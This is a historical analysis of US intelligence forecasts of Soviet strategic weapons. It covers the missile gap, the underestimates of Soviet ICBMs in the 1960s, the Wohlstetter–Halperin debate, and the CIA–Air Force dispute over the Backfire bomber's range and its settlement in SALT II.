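| Estimate | Agency | Launchers in 1961 | Launchers in mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Joint estimate | 500 missiles, by mid-1960 to mid-1962 | |
| February 1960 | Joint estimate | 140–200 | 350–450 |
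| | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | CIA | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| | State Department | 75–125 | 200–450 |
| | Air Force | at least 120 | 550 |
| | Army and Navy | "a few" | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | Joint estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |
| Actual | | 4 | 91, then a plateau of 209 |

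Garthoff dates the plateau of 209 Soviet launchers to 1963–65, so the Soviets must have reached it after mid-1963. In June 1961 the Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have about 1,450 launchers by 1966, a number it did not reach until 1971.

The Army and Navy came closest each time they gave a separate figure. They had something to gain from a low number, since a large Soviet missile force strengthened the Air Force's claim on the defense budget. That is a reason to check their argument, but their reasoning about the missing sites was good.

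In June 1961, the analysts thought reasonably good evidence supported a minimum of two to four launch complexes, each probably with four or six launchers, for a total of 8 to 24 launchers. They nevertheless estimated 50 to 100, based on their "sense of the tempo of the program" and their judgment of how much they had missed. Three months later, after far better photographs, the joint estimate was 10 to 25, close to the June minimum.

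### What ended the missile gap

A U-2 flight might have settled the question in 1960, but Soviet air defenses shot it down on 1 May. It was supposed to photograph Plesetsk and Yur'ya, both of which later proved to be ICBM complexes. Analysts then had to wait for the Corona satellites. The first successful mission, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights together, according to Bird and Bird. Another Corona mission photographed Plesetsk in December, but the pictures were not clear enough to confirm any launchers there.

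A central assumption of the forecasts was that the Soviets would deploy the SS-6 widely. Analysts had seen its continued testing as the best evidence for this, but Soviet engineers also used the SS-6 to launch spacecraft. Because they had another reason to keep firing it, the testing was weaker evidence than analysts had thought.

In October 1960 Moscow Radio announced that the head of the Soviet missile forces, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, had died in an air crash. CIA analysts noticed an unusual number of flights into Tyuratam, and clandestine sources later told of an explosion there. Analysts gradually concluded that a new type of ICBM had blown up. Launches in February and March 1961 confirmed that the Soviets were testing such a missile, later called the SS-7.

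Penkovsky, the CIA's source in the Soviet military, first met his American and British handlers in April 1961. On 16 May the CIA circulated a report in which he called the missile gap a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM program when it was practically nonexistent. He also warned that the Soviet Union would eventually have many missiles. The report strongly impressed Inlow, who decided that the evidence for Soviet ICBM production and deployment "really hadn't been much."

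The photographs that changed the estimate came in the summer of 1961. The agencies issued their revision on 21 September, and its text survives as the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). By then they had positively identified three ICBM complexes under construction and thought a fourth was possible. Analysts combined several findings:

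1. The launch pads at the new complexes closely resembled a recently built pair at Tyuratam. From the dimensions and equipment there, analysts concluded that the Soviets had designed these pads for the smaller missile they were still testing.
2. The new missiles were not ready. Between January and mid-September Soviet crews had attempted 26 launches of new vehicles, and only about half had succeeded.
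3. Yur'ya, the most advanced of the complexes, had been under construction since the autumn of 1959 and would not be finished until early 1962. If even a simple complex took two years, the Soviets could not have built a large force quickly.
4. Many of the areas that analysts had suspected contained no ICBM complex, and American intelligence now had good coverage of more than half of the territory where the Soviets were most likely to put one.

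The agencies therefore estimated 10 to 25 launchers and expected no marked increase for some months. The low end allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and perhaps Plesetsk, and the high end for a few undetected complexes.

The photographs were the more important evidence, but analysts needed the test data to interpret them. On their own, the photographs showed ICBM complexes under construction in several parts of the country, as the Air Force had predicted. The Air Force argued that the Soviets could adapt the new pads for the SS-6. The test data showed that the pads were probably for a different missile, which did not yet work reliably.

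Penkovsky contributed less to the revision than his reputation might suggest. He told the CIA that the gap was a bluff, but that claim did not come from the secret Soviet documents he photographed, from which analysts learned a great deal about how the missile forces were organized. The CIA had already lowered its 1961 figure to 50–100 by 8 May, a week before it circulated his report, and the June estimate kept that range. His debriefings had begun in April, so he may have influenced the earlier reduction, but the figure fell to 10–25 only after the summer's satellite photographs.

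In September the Air Force still did not accept the joint estimate, though it cut its own figure for mid-1961 from at least 120 to about 50. It argued, among other things, that the Soviet Union's "current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability." Khrushchev was then pressing the West over Berlin, but he would also have had reason to do so if he had few missiles and wanted to hide the shortage.

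Once the other agencies could count sites under construction, they forecast 75–125 launchers by mid-1963; the actual figure was 91. They also concluded that most Soviet missiles could reach Europe but not the United States. They declined to give a number beyond mid-1963. Soviet ICBM deployment leveled off soon afterward, then grew rapidly with a new generation of missiles, faster than American analysts expected.

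## The underestimate of Soviet missiles in the 1960s

By 1963 American analysts could count Soviet ICBMs accurately, but for the next several years they forecast far fewer than the Soviet Union went on to build. Satellite photographs showed that the force had leveled off at about 200 launchers, and U.S. intelligence agencies expected modest growth after that. By 1970 the Soviet Union had 1,371 launchers, more than the United States.

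Garthoff gives the long-range forecasts from each year's NIE on Soviet strategic attack forces:

| Estimate | ICBM launchers forecast | By when | Deployed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1963 | 400–700 | 1969 | 858 |
| October 1964 | 400–700 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1964, Air Force dissent | 600–900 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| October 1965 | 500–800 | mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| | 500–1,000 | mid-1975 | 1,601 |
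| October 1966 | 800–1,100 | mid-1971 | passed 1,450 during 1971 |
| | 800–1,200 | mid-1976 | 1,601 |
| October 1967 | 1,000–1,300 | 1972 | about 1,565 |
| October 1968 | 1,100–1,500 | 1978 | 1,601 in 1976 |
| September 1969 | at least 1,300 | | 1,601 in 1976 |

In 1964 the agencies kept the previous year's numbers but pushed them back a year, just before the force began to grow quickly. The Air Force usually forecast more missiles than the CIA, but even the top of its range was a third too low. In 1969 the CIA declined to give a maximum, while the military services set one of 1,800. The final figure of 1,601 was a limit set by the 1972 Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreement, without which the Soviet Union might have built more.

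### How far ahead the photographs could show

The same estimates were accurate about the present and the next year or two. Construction times explain much of the difference. An ICBM launcher took about a year and a half to finish and a missile submarine about two and a half years, according to the strategist Albert Wohlstetter's *Is There A Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). Analysts who had a photograph of a half-built launcher could predict fairly reliably what would be there when it was finished. Wohlstetter checked official estimates of how many launchers already under construction would be ready by a given date. On average the estimates were 3 percent too low for ICBMs and 2 percent too high for submarine missiles.

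Most of the launchers in a five-year forecast made in 1964 were ones the Soviets had not yet begun to build, and their number depended on the analysts' view of what Soviet leaders wanted. In the foreword to Steury's collection of estimates, the CIA's chief historian, Kay Oliver, writes that by the mid-1960s the agencies were rapidly getting better at describing Soviet forces "a few years hence." This is true of forecasts one or two years ahead, but the five-year forecasts were among the worst in the record.

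The count of 858 for mid-1969 looks too low. The Defense Department reported in January 1968 that the Soviet force had grown from 340 launchers to 720 in the year to October 1967. At a similar rate, it would have passed 858 well before mid-1969. If the count is too low, the 1963 forecast was further off than the table shows.

### "A satisfactory deterrent"

The estimators thought that Soviet leaders wanted enough missiles to deter an American attack and would stop once they had them. A special estimate in November 1961 said that "several hundred" ICBMs would seem to meet that need. In 1964 the agencies agreed without dissent that the Soviet Union would not try to match the United States in total missiles and bombers, and the estimators repeated this judgment for four years. The 1965 forecast rested explicitly on the assumption that the Soviets wanted "a satisfactory deterrent," and Garthoff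 notes that it took no account of any other purpose the missiles might serve.

The first part of this reasoning was sound. A few hundred missiles in protected sites could survive an attack and destroy the attacker's cities. A 1958 study by the National Planning Association, a private research group, had estimated that destroying a large country's main population centers would take no more than 200 warheads. The Soviets happened to have about that many ICBMs in 1964 and 1965, so the pause must have looked like confirmation. In April 1965 the Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, said publicly that there was no sign the Soviets wanted a force as large as the American one. But the Soviets may have paused for another reason, such as to wait for better missiles, and they carried out the later buildup with a new generation of ICBMs.

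Garthoff finds the estimators' reluctance to expect parity hard to understand. The United States also said it wanted its missiles mainly for deterrence, yet it was deploying more than 1,000 ICBMs and a large force of missile submarines. Soviet planners could be expected to want a similar margin in case many of their missiles were destroyed. They also wanted to be treated as the political equals of the United States, and a much smaller missile force would have signaled that they were not. The estimators assumed that Soviet leaders held a theory of deterrence that was popular in Washington, although the United States had not followed it when deciding how many missiles to buy.

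The estimators were slow to accept that the Soviet Union would try to match the American missile force. In 1966 they conceded that the Soviets would also want to limit the damage in a war and to support their foreign policy, but expected them to avoid provoking the United States into building more missiles. The Air Force recorded a mild dissent that year, saying that the Soviets wanted "at least numerical parity." In 1967 the joint estimate treated matching the American number as the low end of the forecast. The estimators did not conclude that "rough parity" was the least the Soviet Union would accept until 1969, the year it passed the United States in ICBMs.

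### Wohlstetter's count

In 1974 Wohlstetter used this record to attack a popular theory of the arms race. The theory held that American officials overestimated how many weapons the Soviet Union would deploy and then built against a threat even larger than their estimate, that the Soviet Union responded to the oversized American force, and that both sides kept spending more. Wohlstetter thought people repeated this theory without ever comparing the forecasts with what the Soviet Union deployed.

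He took his forecasts from the Posture Statements, the reports in which the Secretary of Defense presented his programs and budget to Congress each year. He gave three reasons for preferring them to the NIEs. The secretaries gave precise numbers, and they used those numbers to justify weapons. They had also said that the top of their range was higher than the highest figure in the intelligence estimates, so if even the top of their range was too low, the NIEs would be too low as well.

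Wohlstetter collected every long-range forecast of Soviet missiles and bombers from 1962 on that could be checked by mid-1972. He left out short-range forecasts, which mostly counted launchers already under construction. That left 51, each with a high and a low figure:

| | Forecasts | Midpoint above the true number | High figure above the true number | Average midpoint as a share of the true number |
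|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 11 | 0 | 2 | 67% |
| Submarine missiles | 15 | 1 | 3 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 2 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 2 | 77% |
| All | 51 | 2 | 9 | |

These percentages make the forecasts look better than they were. A 1970 forecast of the 1972 total included all the missiles that already existed, so it could come close even if the analyst had no idea what the Soviets would build next. Wohlstetter therefore subtracted the launchers already finished or under construction and compared only the additions. The midpoint of the secretaries' forecasts was a third of the number of ICBMs the Soviets then added and just under half the number of submarine missiles. He saw no sign that the secretaries learned from their mistakes. In January 1968, after the Soviet ICBM force had more than doubled in a year, the Secretary still expected the Soviets to slow down.

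The result is strong for missiles, but the 51 forecasts are much weaker evidence than 51 independent ones would be. They came from about a decade of annual statements, mostly about the same Soviet buildup, and a defense secretary who kept the same mistaken assumption would repeat the error each year. Nearly half of the forecasts concerned bombers, where the usual error was expecting the Soviets to retire old aircraft sooner than they did, not failing to foresee a buildup.

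The starting date also helped Wohlstetter's case. He began his count in February 1962, a few months after the missile gap collapsed. A count that began in 1955 would have included the forecasts of 800 heavy bombers and 500 ICBMs. He did discuss the missile gap, and pointed out that in the same years the agencies had underestimated Soviet missiles aimed at Europe by about as much as they had overestimated ICBMs. That supports his view that American officials sometimes estimated too high and sometimes too low. He said they were also sometimes correct.

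In a second article, *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)* (1974), Wohlstetter argued that even a large overestimate need not lead to a buildup. McNamara had cited the size and likely growth of the Soviet missile force as a reason not to build a full missile defense of American cities, because the Soviets could overwhelm it. In this case, expecting a stronger adversary led the United States to do less. The reverse had happened in the early 1950s, when officials spent heavily on air defenses partly because they did not expect Soviet ICBMs until the late 1960s. Wohlstetter also thought it odd to speak of a race when American spending on strategic forces had fallen by almost two-thirds since the late 1950s while Soviet spending rose.

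### The replies

*Foreign Policy* printed three comments after the second article, the sharpest by Morton Halperin and Jeremy Stone, two advocates of arms control. They objected that nobody had claimed the United States "invariably" overestimated Soviet forces, and that the one quotation Wohlstetter offered had no source and was about who set the pace of the arms race. By their account, American analysts were slow to believe that the Soviets could invent a weapon, then too quick to assume they could mass-produce it, and finally surprised by how long production continued. They considered the missile forecasts of the 1960s an example of the third error and thought Wohlstetter had made too much of it.

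Their more important objection was that he had counted the wrong things. The danger from a missile force depends on how accurate the missiles are and how many warheads they carry, as well as on how many there are. Halperin and Stone listed several official forecasts that had been too alarming:

- In 1967 McNamara said the United States had to plan on the Soviets having antiballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming warheads, around their major cities by the early 1970s. Only Moscow ever got them.
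- The same year he said that China might test a long-range missile within months. Halperin and Stone dated the first such test to 1973.
- In 1970 Melvin Laird, by then Secretary of Defense, said the Soviets might have MIRVs by mid-1971. MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles) are several warheads on one missile that can each strike a different target. In 1974 the Soviets were still testing them.

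These cases show that American officials overestimated some Soviet weapons while underestimating others, but they are a weaker defense of the missile forecasts. Laird was speaking in 1970, and the worst of those forecasts dated from 1964 and 1965, so his error could not have offset theirs at the time. Halperin and Stone also did not calculate whether the overestimates and underestimates canceled out. Their claim that Wohlstetter had failed to show an underestimate of the overall threat is reasonable, because he had shown an underestimate only of the number of missiles and bombers.

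Halperin and Stone also objected, fairly, that nobody outside the government could check whether Wohlstetter had picked a favorable sample. The Defense Department had declassified the forecasts he used but kept secret the parts of the same documents that dealt with other weapons. They requested the rest under the Freedom of Information Act.

Later figures support their point about warheads. By Garthoff's count, the United States added 1,060 missiles and bombers to its strategic forces from 1963 to 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 from 1968 to 1972. The United States then stopped adding missiles because putting MIRVs on the ones it had was a better use of its money. The Soviet Union passed it in total missiles and bombers in 1973 but fell further behind in warheads. The first Soviet missiles with MIRVs entered service in 1975, five years after the American ones, and in 1980 the United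 States still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000. A reader of Wohlstetter's tables would have learned, correctly, that the Soviets were building missiles faster than predicted, but could easily have concluded that they were ahead.

Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, agreed with Wohlstetter but gave what may be the best example against him. He recalled that American analysts in the early 1960s expected the Soviets to deploy about 2,000 long-range ABM interceptors and 6,000 to 8,000 short-range ones. By 1974 the Soviets had fewer than 100 long-range interceptors and none that were clearly short-range. The United States had built MIRVs partly to get through the defenses it expected, which is the overreaction that the arms-race theory describes. Nitze thought the Soviets then dropped the interceptors because they would not work against so many warheads. If he was right, the forecast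 failed partly because the United States acted on it, so what the Soviets deployed is a poor test of how good the forecast was.

The third comment came from the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had coined the phrase "missile gap." He thought the intelligence agencies had been even more complacent than Wohlstetter said.

Paul C. Warnke, a Defense Department official in the Johnson administration, replied to Wohlstetter in the same magazine in 1975. *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, by his grandson (Warnke, 2019), notes that he did not dispute Wohlstetter's numbers but attacked the premise that a lead in nuclear weapons was worth having. He compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill, each copying the other and getting nowhere, and proposed that the United States suspend many of its new programs to see whether the Soviet Union would do the same. His argument does not rebut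 the charge of underestimation and in one respect strengthens it, because anyone who believed in 1964 that each side copied the other would have expected the Soviet Union to build about 1,000 ICBMs, a better forecast than the NIE's.

### Did the analysts overcorrect?

Wohlstetter gave two explanations for the low forecasts. One was the deterrence assumption, and the other was that the public embarrassment of the missile gap had pushed officials to the opposite extreme. The two explanations imply different timing. If analysts were overcorrecting, their forecasts should have been lowest in the months after September 1961, when the embarrassment was fresh, and then risen.

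The special estimate of November 1961 was too low, but Garthoff finds that the main NIEs of September 1961 and July 1962 were still somewhat too high. In February 1962 McNamara forecast that the Soviets would have 350 to 650 ICBMs by mid-1967. Wohlstetter puts the true number at 570, which is within that range, and Garthoff puts it at nearly 700, just above it. The forecasts became much less accurate in 1964 and 1965, when the Soviet force had stopped growing and the estimators were most confident that it had reached a satisfactory size.

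Forecasts of other weapons are also evidence against the idea that analysts had become more cautious in general. The agencies raised their forecast of Soviet missiles aimed at Europe in both 1962 and 1963, and in the late 1960s they still described a possible Soviet deployment of up to 7,000 ABM launchers. This evidence is not decisive, since analysts who had been badly wrong about ICBMs might have become cautious only about ICBMs.

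The Air Force's low forecast is the hardest to explain by the deterrence assumption. The Air Force had long argued that the Soviets wanted decisive superiority, which ought to have led it to a high forecast. Yet in 1964 it accepted the statement that they would not try to match the United States, and forecast 600 to 900 launchers. The missile gap had discredited its earlier numbers more than any other agency's, so it may have overcorrected. The assumption seems enough to explain the other agencies' low forecasts. Those forecasts rose as the agencies loosened the assumption, although part of the increase came from counting launchers that the Soviets had since begun to build.

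The assumption that the Soviets wanted only a minimum deterrent does not fully explain the underestimates after 1966. The estimators had dropped it by then, but they still expected the buildup to end soon. Wohlstetter attributes some of this error to the budget calendar. Officials in Washington debated spending every winter, when bad weather could slow Soviet construction, and they and outside advisers took brief pauses as evidence that the program was "leveling off." A pause could also mean that the Soviets were preparing to deploy a newer missile.

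According to Garthoff, the low forecasts heightened concern from the late 1960s about the Soviet buildup and led the agencies to reconsider what Soviet leaders wanted. Wohlstetter's articles helped bring about Team B's rival estimate, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which extended his charge of underestimation from the number of Soviet weapons to the motives behind them.

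## The dispute over the range of the Backfire bomber

In 1976 the intelligence agencies were also arguing about the range of the Backfire bomber, a swing-wing jet that the Soviets called the Tu-22M. An American satellite had first photographed it at a factory in Kazan in August 1969. The agencies agreed that it could attack ships at sea and targets in Europe and China. The Air Force thought it could also mount a serious attack on the United States without refueling, while the CIA came to think it could barely do so.

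The answer affected SALT, the arms talks between the two countries. At Vladivostok in November 1974, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to limit each side to 2,400 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. If the Backfire was a heavy bomber, each one would count toward that limit. The Soviet Union was over the limit in November 1978 even without counting Backfires, with 2,504 ICBM launchers, submarine-missile launchers and heavy bombers by the two governments' agreed count (reproduced in Federation of American Scientists 1979).

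In *The Backfire Bomber and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks*, the Air Force colonel Stephen Croker (1980) traces how the American position shifted. In 1973 Paul Nitze, then the Pentagon's representative at the talks, tried to raise the Backfire, but Henry Kissinger told the delegation to drop it. After Vladivostok, Kissinger told reporters that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber, then told senators that the question was still open. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger doubted that the Soviets could be made to count it but told the chief negotiator to "try it anyway." The Soviet draft treaty left out the Backfire, but the American draft a month later, in March 1975, listed it as a heavy bomber.

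The American delegation considered only how far the Backfire could fly without refueling. American bombers depended heavily on tanker aircraft, and officials in Washington wanted to keep those tankers out of the talks. The agencies spent years disputing the Backfire's unrefueled range partly because a more realistic comparison that included refueling would have been awkward for the United States.

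### From photographs to range

Nobody in Washington could measure the range directly. Analysts built it up from a chain of estimates, which The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* describes:

1. They measured the aircraft in satellite photographs. By the mid-1970s the best of these showed details smaller than 30 centimeters, and analysts could check their measurements against aircraft of known size at the same airfield, such as the Bear.
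2. They worked out the volume inside the fuselage and wings.
3. They judged how much of that volume held fuel, and so how much the fuel weighed.
4. They estimated how efficiently the engines burned it. Analysts thought the engines were modified versions of those on the Tu-144, the Soviet supersonic airliner.
5. They chose a flight profile, meaning the height and speed at which the bomber would fly each part of its mission.

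The Backfire's range depended heavily on how it was flown. The Heritage Foundation's *The Soviet Backfire Bomber* (1978) includes a 1975 technical table showing that the engines burned more than three times as much fuel per unit of thrust with the afterburners on. The table lists a combat radius (the distance the bomber can fly out and still return) of 6,000 kilometers if it stayed high all the way, but only 4,250 if it flew low near the target. The Air Force's estimate of a long range assumed subsonic flight at high altitude, but the Backfire's swing wings and pointed shape suggested that it was meant for supersonic dashes and low-level attacks.

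The Breguet range equation, a standard formula for a jet in steady cruise, shows how these estimates combine:

R = (V / c) × (L / D) × ln(W₁ / W₂)

Here R is the range, V the speed, and c the weight of fuel the engines burn per hour for each unit of thrust. L/D is the ratio of lift to drag. W₁ is the aircraft's weight at the start and W₂ its weight once the fuel is gone. The last term is a natural logarithm.

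Croker gives the Backfire a maximum take-off weight of 270,000 pounds, or about 122 tonnes. With that weight and all the other terms held constant, the range depends on the fuel load as follows:

| Fuel (tonnes) | Weight without fuel (tonnes) | ln(W₁ / W₂) | Range compared with 50 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 72 | 0.527 | 100% |
| 54 | 68 | 0.585 | 111% |
| 65 | 57 | 0.761 | 144% |
| 68 | 54 | 0.815 | 155% |

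Raising the fuel load from 50 to 65 tonnes, an increase of 30 percent, adds 44 percent to the range, because the take-off weight is fixed and the aircraft must therefore weigh 15 tonnes less without fuel. If the analyst instead keeps the weight without fuel at 72 tonnes and lets the take-off weight rise, the gain is only 22 percent. Analysts estimating the range must therefore also estimate the empty weight, which a photograph does not show.

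Because the three terms are multiplied together, errors in them compound. The Air Force's 1976 estimate was 46 percent above the range that became known after the Cold War. An analyst who overestimated each term by about 13.5 percent would have been wrong by that much without making any single assumption that looked extreme.

### Keegan's objections and the CIA's answers

Until 1975 the agencies largely agreed that the Backfire could fly about 5,200 nautical miles without refueling (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometers). CIA analysts then lowered their own figure. They had told the other agencies about the new analysis by April 1975, but the argument became fierce only in 1976. These were the main figures:

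| Estimate | Unrefueled range (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| Most agencies, before the CIA's revision | about 5,200 |
| Air Force, 1976 | 5,400 |
| CIA and State Department, 1976 | 3,525–4,150 |
| Figure known after the Cold War | about 3,700 |

Accounts of the revision have confused the size of the cut with the new range. The Space Review gives the CIA's new range as 1,200 nautical miles, but that must be roughly how much the CIA cut from the old figure. Team B, which had access to the classified studies, reported the CIA's new combat radius as 1,850 to 2,100 nautical miles, down from about 2,800. Doubling the new radius gives a range of 3,700 to 4,200 nautical miles, close to the CIA figures in the table and roughly 1,200 below the old consensus. A bomber with a total range of 1,200 nautical miles would have had trouble reaching much of Western Europe and returning, and nobody in the dispute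 proposed a range that short.

Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, was the leading opponent of the new estimate. He asked why the CIA's figure was so much lower than everyone else's. Two American aircraft makers, General Dynamics and North American Rockwell, had produced higher estimates, as had Britain's Royal Air Force and the technical intelligence division of Keegan's own service. CIA analysts replied that all of these studies made the same unverified assumptions: that fuel filled most of the available space, that the engines were an uprated version of the airliner's, and that the aircraft took off and cruised with the best possible aerodynamics.

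This was a good answer, since four studies that agree because they share their assumptions are not much better evidence than one. The CIA also had new data. Team B said the reanalysis was based on twelve observed Backfire missions, and The Space Review finds signs that the CIA had intercepted communications and photographs of the landing gear, which would not have been visible from a satellite.

Keegan's other objections were narrower. He pointed out that the production model, the Backfire B, had a larger wing than the prototypes and lacked their bulky pods, which should have helped it fly farther. CIA analysts cited an unpublished NASA study that found the larger wing also created more drag, enough to cancel the gain. Keegan also cited the aircraft's angle at takeoff and the extra lift it might get close to the ground. These could affect how heavy a load it could take off with, but the CIA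 analysts thought they made little difference to its maximum range.

The Space Review's account is openly unsympathetic to Keegan and relies largely on CIA papers, so his case may look weaker there than it did at the time. A naval intelligence officer who reviewed the dispute in August 1976 wrote that the answers were "determined to a large extent by the assumptions with which one starts." Keegan proposed two aerospace executives for an independent review, and the CIA accepted them.

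### An outside estimate

Two journalists without access to secret intelligence made the best check on the fuel estimate. In January 1977 *Aviation Week*, an American trade magazine, printed a grainy photograph of a Backfire in flight. Bill Sweetman and Doug Richardson, of the rival British magazine *Flight International*, enlarged and traced the photograph, used the published dimensions to draw the aircraft from above and from the side, and worked out how much fuel it could hold.

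They concluded that the thin outer wings could not hold much fuel and that the tanks could not extend forward to the cockpit. Tanks that long would have put nearly all the fuel ahead of the aircraft's center of gravity, and the crew could not have kept the aircraft in balance as the fuel burned off. That left room for about 50 tonnes of fuel, too little for the range the Air Force had estimated. In 1992 Sweetman obtained a fact sheet from Tupolev, the bomber's designer, that gave the figure as 54 tonnes.

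Croker and the Heritage Foundation both reproduced a published figure of about 68 tonnes of fuel. At a take-off weight of 122 tonnes, assuming 68 tonnes of fuel instead of 54 increases the calculated range by 39 percent. That increase is most of the difference between the Air Force's figure of 5,400 nautical miles and the later figure of 3,700, although the Air Force may not have used exactly these weights.

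The CIA's figures imply a fuel load close to Sweetman's. Team B reported that the CIA's reanalysis described an aircraft weighing about 236,000 pounds with a 10,000-pound payload. If Croker's empty weight of 114,790 pounds is right, that leaves about 50 tonnes for fuel. The CIA may have used a different empty weight, so the match could be partly coincidence.

### Who was under pressure

In August 1976 the dispute reached the press. *Reckless Concession* (1976), a newspaper column preserved in the CIA's files, claimed that the agency had used partial data to cut its estimate of the Backfire's range by about half, and that the new figure would suit an administration looking for a reason to give way at SALT. The actual cut was between a fifth and a third. George Bush, then DCI, forwarded the column to the White House and wrote that it made him "want to climb a wall."

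In September *Aviation Week* alleged that someone had manipulated the intelligence. George Bush sent senators the story and his reply with his *Letter to the Honorable Howard H. Baker, Jr. from George Bush* (1976). He wrote that he had never received a suggestion to slant an estimate and that analysts would have resigned first. He also told President Ford that he was thinking of asking a congressional oversight committee to investigate.

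The timing counts against the charge, although a shorter range did make it easier to leave the Backfire out of a treaty. The CIA's analysts circulated their new work in April 1975, a month after American negotiators had put the Backfire on their list of heavy bombers, so the work undercut the official position at the time. In March 1977 the official position was still that the Backfire resembled the Bison and should count as a heavy bomber, and the CIA had not published its lower estimate of the range.

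There is also an allegation of pressure from the other side, which Sweetman published in 2015. The CIA had hired the aircraft company McDonnell Douglas to analyze the Backfire. According to Sweetman, an engineer there told him that Keegan had threatened the company's contract to supply the F-15 fighter unless the team changed its numbers, and that the company's chief executive refused. The account may be true, but one unnamed engineer's recollection is too weak as evidence to explain much of the Air Force's estimate.

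Robert Clark, who wrote a textbook on intelligence analysis, offers an explanation that does not involve a threat. American analysts had predicted a new Soviet intercontinental bomber, and he thinks some of them then picked out evidence that fitted the prediction. An American bomber of the Backfire's size could easily have had intercontinental range, but Soviet bombers used fuel less efficiently.

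### What the bomber was for

Even an exact range would not have settled whether the Backfire was a heavy bomber, because there was no agreement on how far a heavy bomber must fly. The Heritage Foundation put the usual dividing line at an unrefueled range of about 3,500 nautical miles, which the Backfire exceeded even on the CIA's lowest estimate of 3,525. Team B reported that some officials thought a radius much below 3,000 nautical miles (a range of about 6,000) would severely limit the aircraft in a strategic role. The Air Force's estimate for the Backfire also fell short of that standard.

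Soviet statements conflicted and did not settle the dispute. Team B noted that the senior Soviet officer at the talks, General Trusov, gave a radius of 2,160 nautical miles, slightly above the CIA's highest figure. Brezhnev told President Ford that the Backfire had half the range of the Bison, which implied a radius of only 1,600 nautical miles based on the American estimate of the Bison's range.

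Much of the argument was therefore about how the Soviets would use the aircraft. They could extend its reach in three ways:

- Tankers could refuel it in flight. Every Backfire that Americans had seen carried a refueling probe.
- It could take off from Arctic bases, closer to the United States.
- It could attack on a one-way flight and land in a third country. Donald Rumsfeld, Ford's last Secretary of Defense, said that Backfires could cover virtually all of the United States this way, without refueling or Arctic bases.

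Critics of the CIA could draw a strong comparison with the FB-111, a smaller American bomber. Team B pointed out that the FB-111's unrefueled radius was below even the lowest estimate for the Backfire, yet the Air Force planned to refuel it in flight and use it against the Soviet Union. If American planners called the FB-111 strategic, the Backfire's range was no reason to classify it differently. But the United States had also kept the FB-111 out of SALT, so the comparison was as good an argument for excluding both aircraft as for counting both.

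The Soviets had too few tankers to refuel their bombers in flight as the Americans did. They had 45 to 50 Bison bombers converted into tankers. Team B calculated that the shortest-ranged version of the Backfire would need two refuelings to reach a radius of over 3,000 nautical miles, so a hundred bombers would need 200. Team B expected a tanker version of the Il-76 transport to fill the gap fairly quickly. In the 1950s, American analysts had forecast hundreds of Soviet tankers because Soviet bombers seemed to need them. This time, CIA analysts took the shortage of tankers as a sign that the Soviets did not plan to use the Backfire on missions that required refueling.

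Team B conceded that there was a case for a purely regional role, citing the small tanker fleet, the limited refueling practice, the short training flights and the absence of Backfires from forward bases such as Anadyr, near Alaska. But it questioned why the Soviets would need so many Backfires for that role when they were already deploying the Fencer, a smaller strike aircraft that could reach most important NATO targets. One good reason was naval attack. By mid-1983 about half of the deployed Backfires belonged to Soviet naval aviation, and their main targets were American aircraft carriers.

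In the National Intelligence Estimate of December 1976, the CIA and the State Department judged the Backfire's capability against the United States without refueling to be "marginal," while the Air Force and the Defense Intelligence Agency called it "significant." The main text held that the Soviets were unlikely to assign Backfires to intercontinental missions, and that if they did so in any numbers, they would almost certainly upgrade the aircraft or build suitable tankers first.

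The Air Force, the DIA, the Army and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons research rejected that conclusion. They accepted that the evidence so far showed only regional and naval missions, but they argued that the Soviets could use the bomber's full range whenever they chose, so it clearly threatened the United States. Only the Air Force predicted that some Backfires would have American targets.

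The dissenters were right that a country can give a capable aircraft a new mission faster than it can build a new aircraft. But the main text had named a sign analysts could look for, a large new tanker force, and none appeared. The evidence on basing was a little less clear. By 1980 Croker was citing reports of Backfire reconnaissance flights from Anadyr, so the Soviets did use the forward base, but they never organized the Backfire force for regular attacks on the United States.

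### How SALT II settled the question

Early in 1976 the Ford administration considered five ways of treating the Backfire. Its options paper, now in the Ford Library, set them out:

1. Postpone the question and sign the rest of the agreement.
2. Leave the number of Backfires unlimited, but restrict their modernization, weapons, bases, tankers and training.
3. Allow a fixed number outside the ceiling, apparently 300.
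4. Count them under the ceiling.
5. Leave them out in exchange for a freeze on the largest Soviet ICBMs.

The drafters thought the fourth option would be the easiest to defend in Congress. They expected opponents to call the second a fraud because it broke the promise of equal ceilings. According to Croker, the fourth was hard to obtain because Johnson, the chief negotiator, concluded that the Soviets would not agree to retire other weapons to make room. Disagreements between the CIA and the DIA had also convinced him that the American argument was weak.

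The final settlement resembled the second option with a limit on production. On 16 June 1979, two days before the signing in Vienna, Brezhnev handed President Carter a written statement. In it he called the Backfire "a medium-range bomber" and promised that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range, by in-flight refueling or any other means, or increase its production rate. Brezhnev then confirmed aloud that this meant no more than 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering the treaty on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to it.

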